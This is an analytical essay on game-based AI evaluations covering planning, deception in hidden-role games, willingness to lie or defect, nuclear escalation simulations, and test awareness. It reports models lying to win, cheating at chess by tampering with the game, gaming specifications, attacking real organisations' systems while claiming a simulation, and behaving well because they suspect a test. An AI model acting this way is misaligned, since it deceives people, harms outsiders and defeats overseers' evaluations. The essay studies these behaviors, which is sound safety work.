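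Whether a model plans internally or through a program it wrote may not matter much for risk. A model that can write a planner in an hour can write another wherever it can run code, provided it knows the rules well enough to program them and is able to practice. An engine that a tester supplies shows nothing about the model, because the model may not have one elsewhere.

### From a planned game to a planned crime

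Winning a long game and carrying out a complicated harmful project both require predicting and comparing consequences. A model that gets better at long games has therefore probably improved at something a harmful project requires.

Planning is easier in a game than in the real world. A chess player can list every legal move, sees every move the opponent makes under the same rules, and finds out who won. An intruder who wants to stay inside a company's network for a month has to think of the options, and most of the things they could try are useless. They don't know who is watching or what those people can do, and they may never learn that someone noticed them in the first week and has been feeding them false documents since.

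*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured some of these difficulties by having models plan ordinary office-style tasks with a given set of software tools. Adding irrelevant tools that looked similar to the useful ones reduced the share of GPT-5's complete plans that were correct from 77.3% to 55.4%. When GPT-5 planned one or a few steps at a time, with feedback, the drop was only from 85.3% to 78.7%. Some tasks were impossible because necessary information was missing, and GPT-5 recognized this in only 40% of cases. Chess puzzles don't test this ability because they always have a solution. GPT-5 dates from August 2025 and another model graded the plans, so the exact figures matter less than the effect of adding irrelevant tools.

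Differences like these underlie the main objection, that searching within closed rules is a separate skill. Stockfish compares millions of possible continuations and plays better than any human, but it couldn't plan a burglary, because somebody has to give it the moves, the rules and the scoring. Working those out is most of the difficulty of a real project. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, by Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, argues more generally that benchmarks can overstate or understate what a system can do elsewhere, because their tasks need precise specifications and automatic grading.

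Stockfish is an extreme case, since a language model can at least attempt both the game and the burglary. The objection still seems right about chess, because a model could gain 500 rating points through better trained reactions without getting better at planning anything else.

One counterargument is that some games do require players to work out an unfamiliar system. Epoch AI treats learning Earthborne Rangers as a stand-in for learning a job because "the core activity of figuring something out from scratch is similar". Someone breaking into an unfamiliar network also has to learn how it works by trying things and seeing how it responds. On this view, planning is the easy part once the player or intruder understands the system well enough.

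This reply applies only to games that hide something important from the player. It makes ARC-AGI-3 more relevant to risk than chess, because Astra had to discover what its actions did and wrote itself notes on how the objects behaved. Earthborne Rangers falls in between, since models can read its rules but have to discover a good strategy. Epoch AI reports that frontier models have averaged above the median human at the game since Astra's release. The reply is weaker for SpireClimb's sequel and barely applies to standard chess.

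Even the unfamiliar games have no adversary who reacts to being studied. The rules of an ARC-AGI-3 game stay the same after the player works them out, whereas a security team that notices an intruder will change the passwords. XiangqiBench has an active opponent but no hidden rules. A game in which an opponent could change some hidden rules without announcing it would be a much better test of the planning that a harmful project needs.

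## Skill at deception

In hidden-role games such as Werewolf, unlike in chess or ARC-AGI-3, players have someone to deceive. The secret side usually wins by making everyone else believe something false, so researchers often treat its wins as evidence of skill at deception.

### What counts as deception

To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to hold a false belief that you don't hold yourself. This is hard to check in an AI system, because nobody can look up what it intends or believes. *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), by Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, therefore defines belief and intention through behavior. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), by Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, illustrates the definitions with a small war game.

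A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It either defends or retreats. A second player, the target, sees this action and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 points if the target doesn't attack, and 1 point for the action that suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak).

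A weak signaller that retreats gives itself away, suffers an attack and ends up with 1 point. If it defends, it looks strong, the target holds off, and it gets 2. So it always defends, and the definitions apply as follows:

- The target believes that the signaller is strong, because it acts as it would if it had seen proof of strength, and would have acted differently on proof of weakness.
- The signaller intends to prevent the attack. If the target were going to hold off anyway, a weak signaller would retreat and collect 3 points.
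- The signaller does not believe that it is strong.

By this definition, the weak signaller therefore deceives the target without saying anything. Yet the target knows that weak signallers always defend, so it still correctly puts the chance that the signaller is strong at 90%. It has a "false belief" only in the sense that it acts as if the signaller were strong. Many bluffs in poker and Werewolf similarly leave opponents unsure without convincing them of anything. To detect whether a lie has convinced its targets, an experimenter has to ask them how confident they are before and after it.

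Language models make many errors, which are different from deception. In the video game Among Us, players defend themselves by reporting where they have been, and models often name rooms they never visited. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, measured a hallucination rate of 64.5% when models kept free-form notes, and 7.8% when they filled in a fixed record that the game software checked. A tester who counted every false statement as a lie would have mistaken many of the first group's errors for deception.

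*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) defines lying as intentionally saying something false, and deception as any statement or action, true or false, that aims to mislead for advantage. Changing the subject to something true can therefore be deception without lying. The paper also calls hallucination "lying without deception", but this contradicts its definition of lying, since a hallucinating model doesn't intend to say anything false.

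Concealment only keeps someone from learning the truth. An impostor that kills in an empty room has concealed the killing, and it begins to deceive the other players when it falsely tells them it was across the ship. The distinction is less clear when a player stays quiet to seem innocent.

A bluff that the rules encourage can meet the full definition of deception. But because all the players have agreed to bluffing, it is evidence that a model can deceive, not that it is inclined to.

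### Cicero in Diplomacy

The best-known dispute over whether a game-playing program deceived anyone concerns Cicero, a Diplomacy player that Meta presented in 2022. In Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and nothing binds them to their promises. A planning program chose Cicero's moves, and a language model wrote messages to go with them. In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice the human average. Meta had trained it to be largely honest, with messages that matched the moves it was planning when it sent them.

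In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) count Cicero among the systems that have learned to deceive. In one game of Diplomacy, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there.

This case easily counts as deception under Park and colleagues' definition, which requires only that a system systematically induces false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whatever Cicero intended. A later survey with the same title, *AI Deception* (2025), uses a similar definition borrowed from research on how animals deceive one another. Ward and colleagues' definition is more demanding, because Cicero must have made the promise in order to change what England did. Meta's defence was roughly that Cicero sometimes changed its plans, which is different from lying about them. That defence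 works for a promise Cicero broke after the position had changed, but less well here, because Cicero made its deal with Germany before its promise to England.

Cicero seems to have won at Diplomacy, a game known for betrayal, mostly through tactics rather than deception. For "More Victories, Less Cooperation" (2024), Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen games between Cicero and people. Cicero consistently outplayed its opponents but had difficulty deceiving and persuading them.

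### Werewolf and the parts of a good lie

To keep up a lie through a long game, a player has to model what the other players know, keep the story consistent, adapt it to new evidence, and coordinate with any partners. Foaster's Werewolf tests of seven models include examples of all four skills, and they are unusually easy to study because Foaster recorded each player's private reasoning next to its public statements.

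Foaster's version has two wolves and four villagers. The wolves choose a victim each night, and everyone votes to eliminate a player each day. One villager, the Seer, learns a player's role every night. Another, the Witch, can save one victim and poison one player during the game.

In one match, the model Kimi-K2, playing a wolf called Hugo, badly misjudged what the other players knew. The wolves attacked Alice on the first night, but nobody died. The next day Hugo wondered aloud why the wolves would choose Alice. Alice quickly pointed out that only the wolves and the Witch could know whom the wolves had attacked.

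Hugo's recovery was much better. He said that he was the Witch and had saved her. He reasoned privately that the real Witch might stay silent to protect herself, and that if she spoke up, he could accuse her of trying to get rid of him. This reasoning is very clear evidence that he intended to deceive. The claim kept Hugo in the game a little longer, until the real Witch poisoned him. A single score for deception would average this recovery with his earlier blunder.

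Coordination can also expose the deceivers. When Grok 4 played both wolves, each defended the other so promptly that villagers played by Qwen3 took it as a sign of guilt. The villagers voted one wolf out, and the Witch poisoned the other.

OpenAI's GPT-5 came first overall and also dominated as a wolf. According to The Decoder's report on the tests, training a model to reason wasn't enough by itself to make it play well. o3 adjusted well to new information, while the smaller reasoning model o4-mini stayed rigid even when its individual arguments were good.

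Foaster gives each model separate ratings as a wolf and as a villager, which is more informative than a single rating. But each pair of models played only ten matches, with each model playing the wolves in about five. With six opponents, each model therefore played about 30 games as the wolves. In 95% of samples that size, a model with a true win rate of 50% would win between 32% and 68% of its games, so small gaps between wolf ratings are weak evidence of a difference in skill.

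Separate ratings for villagers and wolves also help because people use the game to test different skills. Werewolf is used in safety research, but Kelly also presents Game Arena's version as a test of the communication and negotiation skills that an office assistant needs. Both uses are reasonable, but they mostly concern different roles. Villagers have to share information honestly and weigh it, while wolves have to distort it. A single rating for both roles can't show which of these a model does well.

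### Among Us: rating deceivers and detectives separately

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's version of Among Us has five crewmates and two impostors. The crewmates move between rooms completing tasks, while the impostors pretend to do the same and kill crewmates when they can. When someone reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, the players talk for three rounds and vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win by finishing their tasks or ejecting both impostors, and the impostors win by outnumbering the crew or surviving to the 50-step limit.

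In April 2025, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models assigned to seats at random. The models received the rules without examples or personalities, and inferred that impostors should mislead other players. A model's Deception Elo rose when it won as an impostor, and its Detection Elo rose when it won as a crewmate.

Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher Deception Elo than the other models. Small and non-reasoning models had about the same Detection Elo as frontier models. In an online summary, also called *Among Us*, the researchers suggest that frontier models win more "because they're better at deception, not at detecting it". That would be bad news, because it would mean the ability to lie is improving faster than the ability to catch liars.

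However, team size could explain why detection ratings bunch together, even if the models differ a lot in skill. There are two impostors and five crewmates, so each player's skill affects the result less on the crewmates' side. Even an excellent detective can lose the vote to four less perceptive crewmates. Both ratings are also based only on wins and losses, and the two impostors share the credit equally even if one of them did all the lying.

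Mirakhor's benchmark, AmongUs-X, tests directly whether models that deceive better win more. Before and after the discussion in each meeting, players estimate how likely each of the others is to be an impostor. A crewmate detects well if its estimates are accurate, and an impostor deceives well if what it says moves the others' estimates in its favor. Mirakhor ran more than 8,700 games with 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

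When different models played each other, the correlation between a model's rating as a crewmate and its skill at detection was 0.81. The correlation between its rating as an impostor and its skill at deception was only 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Staying alive predicted the impostor rating better, with a correlation of 0.47. In games between copies of the same model, every model scored below zero for deception, apparently because discussion made the crew more suspicious of the impostor.

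This is less surprising given that an impostor in AmongUs-X can also win without relying on deception, by keeping out of sight until time runs out or by choosing when to kill. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) claims instead that impostors "must deceive to survive".

Mirakhor also found that detection improved with size among the open models while deception did not, the opposite of Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's result on progress. This fits the suspicion that the earlier result arose partly because each detective's influence was diluted, although the two studies also used different models and harnesses.

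The weak correlation isn't conclusive either. With about 20 models, a correlation of 0.22 is compatible with a true value from roughly −0.25 to 0.6. Mirakhor's software also supplies some of the deception, because impostors without help often confessed or mentioned where the body was. It gives them an alibi and a menu of three lies, and rejects statements that would expose them. With this filter on, the share of impostors' statements that contained a deceptive alibi rose from 17.8% to 54.6%. If every model picks from the same menu, differences in how well they invent lies will hardly show. The measure also misses some of the best deception, because an impostor who fakes its tasks so convincingly that nobody ever suspects it has no suspicion to talk down.

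A model that fools the other players may still be caught by someone who can look inside it. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of the small model Phi-4. One probe, trained on unrelated examples of honest and dishonest text, ranked a random deceptive turn in the game above a random honest one about 99% of the time. But deceptive turns nearly always come from impostors, so the probe may have partly been detecting the role, as the researchers acknowledge.

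### Blood on the Clocktower

Patel's November 2026 experiment used newer models and a more complicated game, Blood on the Clocktower, in which every player has a character with a special power. The evil players know who their teammates are, including their leader, the Demon, while the good players know only their own characters. Each day everyone votes on whom to execute, and each night the Demon secretly kills someone. The good team wins by executing the Demon before the Demon kills them off.

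Most good characters receive clues about who is evil. Some clues are false, because evil players interfere with them or because of quirks in the rules. An evil player therefore has to invent a character, claim clues the character might have received, and keep those claims consistent with what the real clues reveal later.

Patel spent about $20,000 on the tests, in which one model filled every seat on the good team and another filled every seat on the evil team. In his 386 games, GPT-6 Astra was 430 points above Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out seven months earlier. Blanco (2026) adds in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, a Spanish account of the experiment, that Astra was 580 points above GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March. GPT-5.4 must have been about 150 points below Opus 4.6, so OpenAI went from 150 points behind that model to 430 points ahead of it in half a year.

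In one game, Astra played evil and Claude Opus 5.5 played good. Harper, the Demon, claimed to be the Investigator, a good character who learns who the evil players might be. Harper's teammate Alex was the Baron, whose power keeps helping the evil team after he dies. Alex privately suggested that Harper accuse him. "I'm expendable," he wrote, especially if an Undertaker could confirm his role.

Harper accused Alex, whom the good team then executed. The real Undertaker, who learns the character of an executed player, announced that Alex had been the Baron and that Harper's information was therefore real. Harper became the most trusted player and kept killing good players at night until evil won.

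The plan used all the skills that Foaster's games illustrated. Alex predicted what a good player would learn, and the team made that true information support a false story. This game is much better evidence of skill at deception than the rating, because the transcript shows the plan, the reason for it and the belief it produced.

The good team's reasoning was much weaker, in keeping with the limits that Patel saw in the models' long-term strategy. Suppose the good players think there is an even chance that Harper is honest, and that an honest Investigator's accusation turns out to be right half the time. If a lying Demon accuses a teammate with probability s, then after the Undertaker's report

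chance that Harper is honest = 0.5 / (0.5 + s)

If Demons betray teammates only 5% of the time, the chance that Harper is trustworthy is 91%, and trusting Harper is sensible. If they do it half the time, the report is no evidence and the chance stays at 50%. The Opus 5.5 players behaved as if Demons almost never betray teammates. The rate is probably higher for an opponent that can think of sacrificing a teammate and has a teammate whose power survives death.

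It is harder to say how often models manage something this elaborate, because Patel chose the game for being impressive. The frequency of such plans across all 386 games would be more informative. According to Blanco, a companion website has 538 games with every player's reasoning, so somebody could count how many include such plans.

### Does winning as the deceiver mean deceiving well?

The 430-point gap comes from games in both roles. Blanco reports that OpenAI's advantage was in the good role, where its models were more sceptical of isolated evidence, and that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models lied almost equally well. If this second-hand account is correct, OpenAI leads what Patel called "The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win" mostly because its models are good at detecting liars.

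Another Clocktower benchmark, Clocktower Radio, publishes separate win rates for good and evil, which can differ considerably between models with similar combined ratings. At one point in spring 2026, its top two models had nearly the same rating, 1747 for Kimi K2.6 and 1743 for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Kimi won 76% of its games as good and 74% as evil, while MiMo won 88% as good but only 58% as evil.

Even a separate rating for the evil role doesn't isolate deception, because evil also wins when the good team is bad at its job. In the simplest model, measured in Elo points,

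evil team's advantage = its skill at lying − the good team's skill at detecting lies

A model can win most of its games as the deceiver without being better at deception than its opponent. In an invented and extreme example, Astra and Opus 4.6 are both rated 0 at deception, but Astra is rated +430 at detection and Opus −430. When Astra plays evil, its advantage is 0 − (−430) = 430 points, so it wins 92% of games. When Astra plays good, its advantage is 430 − 0 = 430 points, so it wins 92% again.

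Evaluations can separate a model's skill at deception from its opponents' skill at detection by having every model deceive the same opponents. If Astra and Opus 4.6 both played evil against one fixed good team, any difference in their results would be due to how they played evil. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso roughly achieve this with random seating, which gives each model a similar mix of crewmates over a couple of hundred games as an impostor. Foaster's matches show how much the opponent can matter. In one match, the Seer caught Grok 4, which then claimed to be the real Seer and accused the other player of being the wolf. This worked against GPT-OSS, the weakest model in the group, but Grok 4's tactics failed against the more methodical Qwen3.

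One Night Ultimate Werewolf is a game with a single night and a single vote, in which some characters can swap other players' roles without their knowledge. In a test earlier in 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 had no measurable advantage as werewolves over the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash when Flash played the villagers.

Opus 4.6 is the weaker model in Patel's comparison, so Astra might still do much better in the same test, but nobody has tried it. The best-controlled comparison of wolves so far shows no sign that a generally stronger model is a better liar, and the result that does show a large gain comes from a test that did not control for the detectives.

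Even with the opponents held fixed, a model could win through better logic rather than better deception. A Demon that works out which good player has the most dangerous information, and kills that player first, may win without lying well. An evil team that counts votes correctly can also decide a close execution. Testers could measure how much deception contributes by removing it, as Chai and colleagues did with the practice tool in XiangqiBench. They could replace everything the evil players say with "I have no information" and leave their kills and votes alone. If Astra still won most of its games, its talk would account for little of its success.

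The luck of the role draw is easier to deal with. The Baron scheme depended on drawing a character who is as useful dead as alive, and some sets of characters favor one side. Clocktower Radio, like Game Arena, has each pair of models play again with the sides exchanged, and Clocktower Radio's *Changelog* (2026) records that since April both games in a pair have used the same random seed. Small samples are still noisy. Kimi's rating of 1747, from 34 matches, has a margin of error of 105 points. A 430-point gap is too large to blame on luck unless it comes from very few games, but luck could often explain smaller gaps between models.

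When all the players on a team are copies of one model, they can probably guess what their partners are thinking, which makes a conspiracy easier to run. Alex and Harper agreed on a sacrifice after a short whisper, and a mixed team might have needed more persuading. Copies on the good team are likely to make the same mistake. A table of Opus 5.5 players accepted Harper's story, and a different model at the table might have objected.

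Mirakhor found a related problem in games where the impostor and the crew were the same model. Impostors generally did better in these games than against a different model's crew, so a self-play score probably overstates how well a model deceives anyone but its own copies. In self-play, the best detectives also tended to survive worst as impostors (correlation −0.62), as one would expect when a model's own skill at detection works against it. Patel's design avoids both problems by using different models for the two teams, but each team still consists of copies of one model. That is somewhat realistic, since a company that deploys one model in many places would also have to worry about copies conspiring.

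The hardest gap to fill is the lack of human players. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, Foaster and Patel all tested models against other models. *Evaluating Large Language Models in a Complex Hidden Role Game* (2025) compared models with human play in Secret Hitler, another hidden-role game, and found that the models talked better than they strategized. Human players could be easier or harder to fool than Opus 5.5. Unlike a model with the full transcript, people forget who said what on the second day, but an experienced Clocktower player has seen Demons sacrifice their minions before and would be less impressed by Harper's correct accusation.

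Cicero did play against people, and its tactics were stronger than its deception, but it is a 2022 program and provides little evidence about Astra. A better test would have Astra play the evil roles in games with experienced human players, who would report whom they suspected before and after each discussion.

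## Willingness to deceive, harm or cheat

Harper, the Demon in Patel's Clocktower game, had to lie to have a real chance of winning. Such lies are evidence of a model's ability to deceive, but little evidence of its disposition to do so.

Bayes' rule makes this more exact. How much a lie should change someone's mind depends on how much likelier it was to come from a model with a general inclination to lie than from one without:

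odds of the inclination after the lie = odds before × P(lie | inclined) / P(lie | not inclined)

In Werewolf, almost any model assigned the wolf role will lie. If models inclined to deceive lie in 99% of such games and other models in 97%, seeing a lie raises the odds that a model is inclined to deceive by only 2%. If a different game lets players do well honestly, and inclined models lie in 60% of games while others lie in 20%, a single lie triples those odds, raising a 50% probability to 75%.

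A game is therefore informative when a well-behaved model would act differently from one willing to deceive, harm or cheat. Designers can allow honest play, let the model choose its own side, or watch for harmful acts that the rules don't allow. Researchers have run experiments of each kind, but the instructions in the prompt often explain much of the result.

### Lying to win an election

*The Secret Agenda* lets a model play honestly. The model reads a record of five rounds of a political game and must give the next speech as a candidate for president. It is secretly the Fascist Leader, whose side wins at once if it wins the vote. Two other players ask which party it belongs to. Lying in a speech is against the assembly's law, but according to the prompt, nobody enforces it. The model can confess and probably lose, or claim to be a Liberal and perhaps win.

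All 38 models lied at least once. That is a low bar, because the number of runs per model went as high as 30. If a model lies with probability q on each run, the chance of at least one lie in n runs is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A model that lies only a tenth of the time has a 96% chance of lying at least once in 30 runs, so the rate of lying is more informative than whether a model ever lied. The paper reports a rate of 100% for leading models of 2025 such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Grok 3 has the lowest reported rate, at two lies in ten trials. However, the paper also notes that data from only two of those ten trials survived the closure of an account, so the low rate may be due to lost data.

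A bigger problem is that the prompt begins by telling the model to play "ruthlessly to win" and that winning is its only concern, which is close to telling it to lie. The result does show that models will put an instruction to win ahead of a token rule against lying, which matters because a company could give a sales agent its targets in similar terms. But the models might not lie without the instruction, and running the same scene without the opening line would be an easy way to check.

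The scoring also looks unreliable in places. In a variant with teams called Truthers and Liars, Claude 3.7 Sonnet said it was aligned with the Liars, which the paper presents as a rare honest admission. Qwen2.5-72B also said it was a Liar, but the paper counts this as deception because Qwen actually led the Truthers. One of these labels is wrong unless the two models had different roles.

### LieCraft: choosing a side

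*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) lets each model choose whether to be a deceiver. Five players go on three missions together. Before each mission, every player secretly chooses to be a cooperator or a defector. Cooperators help the mission and try to identify the defectors, who sabotage it and earn a bonus for not getting caught.

The game has ten themes, all with the same rules. One is a fantasy quest, and most of the others resemble real work. In the hospital theme, for example, defectors secretly favor some patients over others. Twelve models from 2024 and 2025 played more than 1,000 games. The table shows how often four of the models cooperated.

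| Model | Fantasy | Finance | Insurance | Policing | All ten themes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5 | 12% | 83% | 95% | 87% | 78% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85% | 15% | 100% | 12% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 13% | 23% | 22% | 20% |

The models had the same rules and the same choice, so the wide gap between Claude and Gemini is good evidence that they differ in something besides skill. Claude rarely chose to be a defector but was the best at it when it did, so a test that measured only skill at deception would have ranked the most cooperative model as the most worrying.

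Olson and colleagues conclude that all the models are willing to act unethically. That seems too strong for Claude. It defected almost entirely in two themes, the fantasy quest and a criminal theme that reverses the moral roles by making the cooperators criminals and having the defectors side with the police. In the other eight themes, it defected about once in 200 choices.

A single number can misrepresent a model's disposition. Gemma, for example, always cooperated as an insurer and almost never as a police officer. Realistic themes did not reliably improve behavior. Averaged over the twelve models, cooperation was 86% in insurance but only 54% in finance, lower than the 60% in the fantasy quest. In the finance theme, defecting means exploiting a volatile market for profit, which some models may have taken for ordinary trading.

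Even a well-meaning player has a reason to defect. The highest score wins, and Olson and colleagues set the rewards so that defectors could expect to score 3 to 10 points more than cooperators, to make up for the risk of getting caught. Gemini's 20% may therefore partly reflect trying to win.

One experiment suggests that the models' decisions to defect depend on more than strategy. It used versions of the open models that had lost most of their tendency to refuse harmful requests. Defection rose substantially in the Gemma and DeepSeek models, and less in Qwen and Llama. If the models chose sides based only on points, weakening refusals shouldn't have affected their choices. The altered models also played worse, though, so general damage to their abilities may account for some of the change.

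### Harm in text adventures

Harm scores from story games are an older approach. The main early benchmark was MACHIAVELLI, which Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in "Do the Rewards Justify the Means?" (2023). It consists of 134 choose-your-own-adventure games with more than half a million scenes, which a language model labelled for deception, harm and the pursuit of power. The number of harmful acts depends on how violent the story is, so the score compares an agent with a player who chooses at random:

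harm score = 100 × (agent's harmful acts / random player's harmful acts)

Pan and colleagues found some tension between earning points and behaving well. They also found that asking language models to act morally made them less harmful, an early sign of how much the prompt affects this kind of result.

TextQuests, which Long Phan and colleagues published in 2025, tests models on 25 Infocom text adventures, such as Zork, from the 1980s. It measures how far a model gets and gives a harm score based on harmful actions in each game, averaged over the games.

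Totaling a model's harmful acts can penalize it for playing well. In Zork, a troll blocks an underground passage, and the usual way past is to kill it. A player who never finds the troll therefore appears less harmful than one who gets through. Suppose one model meets 10 situations with a harmful option and takes it twice, while a better player meets 40 and takes it six times. The second model does three times as much harm, but it chooses harm in 15% of those situations, compared with 20% for the first. A fairer measure is harm per opportunity, counting only situations where the player could also have got past without harming anyone. The problem is smaller in MACHIAVELLI, where the story moves forward whatever the player chooses.

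Even the better measure would provide little evidence of how a model treats real people. In Zork, the player is meant to steal the jeweled egg, and readers of adventure stories would expect the hero to take it.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In "Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making" (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran crisis simulations in which copies of one model led eight fictional countries. All five models they tested tended to escalate conflicts, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The most extreme was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training.

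In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran longer crises with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games, totalling 329 turns. On each turn, each leader announced an intention and chose an action that didn't have to match it. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The models did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level actions, but once the crisis turned nuclear, it usually went further than it had said it would.

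These numbers are alarming, but the design partly explains them. Every game ended with a winner, so a concession mostly helped the opponent. The briefing described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. In one scenario, the rising power's briefing included the line "this opportunity may not come again", which Claude cited as its reason for pressing ahead.

The software also caused occasional accidents, replacing the chosen action with a more aggressive one. An accident occurred at least once in 86% of games. Both times that GPT-5.2 ended up in all-out nuclear war, it had chosen a less extreme action. Payne still counts those two games as strategic war, so accidents may have raised the other rates too.

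The study has no human players for comparison. According to Payne, earlier work by Max Lamparth and colleagues found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

GPT-5.2's behavior with and without a deadline is more convincing evidence than the overall rates. In games without a deadline, it lost all four of its matches against other models and used nuclear weapons only 17% of the time. With a deadline, it won six of eight and used them every time. Payne acknowledges that each deadline came with a particular scenario, so the scenario may have mattered as much as the deadline. Either way, GPT-5.2's restraint depended on the circumstances, and a tester who ran only the open-ended games would have called it a restrained model.

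### Cheating at chess

Launching a nuclear strike in Payne's game and bombing Toulouse in Civilization were both legal moves, so they are easier to excuse as part of playing the game than breaking the rules is.

In "Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models" (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, tested whether models would cheat at chess. Specification gaming means scoring well in a way that the people who set the task didn't intend. The researchers told models to beat Stockfish, a powerful chess engine, and gave them access to the computer running the game. A model that played honestly was almost certain to lose.

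Some models cheated at chess by tampering with the game environment. *TIME* magazine reported in February 2025 on a study in which OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its games and succeeded in 6%, while DeepSeek R1 tried in 11%. A later version of the study also listed OpenAI's o3 among the models that cheated without prompting. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to cheat only after a hint that normal play wouldn't work.

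Unlike GPT-6 Astra's overpowered card in Earthborne Rangers, this was not legal play. Anyone who asks for a win at chess expects the model to play chess, so it is a weak defense that the instruction didn't say to win fairly, or that a model with access to a computer might take the whole machine to be the puzzle. That defense also doesn't explain why models with the same instruction behaved so differently.

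These models are now old, and the best evidence on newer ones comes from outside games. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested models up to Gemini 3 Pro on eight tasks with a tempting shortcut. In one, a sales agent can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model must summarize a set of articles, one of which is missing, and can either report the gap or make up a summary.

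Every frontier model took the shortcut at least some of the time in most of the tasks. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least. In four pairs of open models, where one was a version of the other with further training in reasoning, the extra training raised the rate of specification gaming by 32% to 170%. Some of the weaker models couldn't get far enough into the harder tasks to cheat, so part of the increase is probably due to greater capability, and a low rate of cheating is reassuring only if the model could have cheated.

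Telling models not to exploit the flaw substantially reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. The cheating that remained is better evidence of a disposition to cheat than anything in the chess study, because unclear instructions can't explain it.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported in July 2026 that it found cheating in all of its tests of cyberattack skills. It treats its counts of cheating attempts as lower bounds, since its monitor may miss some. A configuration error made one test impossible to solve, and the model tried so persistently to cheat that it set off a security alert. That model was in much the same position as a model playing chess against Stockfish, with no honest way to succeed. This similarity makes it less likely that the chess result was an artifact of a simplified experiment.

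### Playing a part

The strongest objection to all the results from games is that the models are acting. Olson and colleagues describe this using the "magic circle", a term from game studies for a space in which people suspend normal social rules. Bluffing at poker, for example, doesn't make someone dishonest at work.

Language models' behavior in games may also reflect their training on a vast amount of fiction, which they are good at continuing. If the prompt introduces a reckless Cold War leader, a model that continues it well will write a reckless speech. Payne calls Gemini "The Madman" for its unpredictability, but some of Gemini's reflections on its own "bravado" repeat the character description it was given.

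LieCraft partly tests this idea. If make-believe were the whole explanation, models should have defected most in the fantasy quest. Qwen2.5 did, but Gemma cooperated far more there than as a police officer. However, all ten themes were still recognizably games with points, so the models may have been playing a part in every one.

The main reply is that this excuse works only for an agent that can tell when it is in a fiction, and models sometimes get this wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which testers mistakenly told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access. The models were connected to the real internet and gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Anthropic found that Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that its surroundings were real.

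The models had a reasonable excuse at the start, since people had told them something false. But we would expect a person in a flight simulator to stop if they began to see real passengers. The cases seem rare. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe, although most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to do the same.

In July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs of an AISI cybersecurity test, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) later replayed the scenario in simulation. The model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real person with no part in the test.

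If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought nobody was real, this information should have made a difference. But it may not have believed what it was told, and in the replays it would have been right. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons to doubt that a belief that nobody was real explains the attacks. Mythos 5 often gave invalid grounds for concluding that its targets were simulated, and it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models.

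The belief that "this is only a simulation" may therefore be partly a rationalization, which a model adopts because it lets the task continue. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad conduct in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right for tests that resemble real work, but it applies less to Werewolf, where the model is correct that it is playing a game and the other players expect it to lie.

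### Test awareness

Conversely, a model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's figure of about 29%. The two figures come from different tests, so they give only a rough indication of the increase.

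A high rate matters because it leaves few examples of how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. If s is the share of cases in which it is suspicious, then

observed misconduct = s × (misconduct when suspicious) + (1 − s) × (misconduct when not suspicious)

Suppose testers observe misconduct in 2% of cases and s, the share of cases with suspicion, is 96%. The misconduct rate in the 4% of cases without suspicion could be 2%, if suspicion made no difference, or 50% (0.02 / 0.04), if all of the misconduct occurred in those cases.

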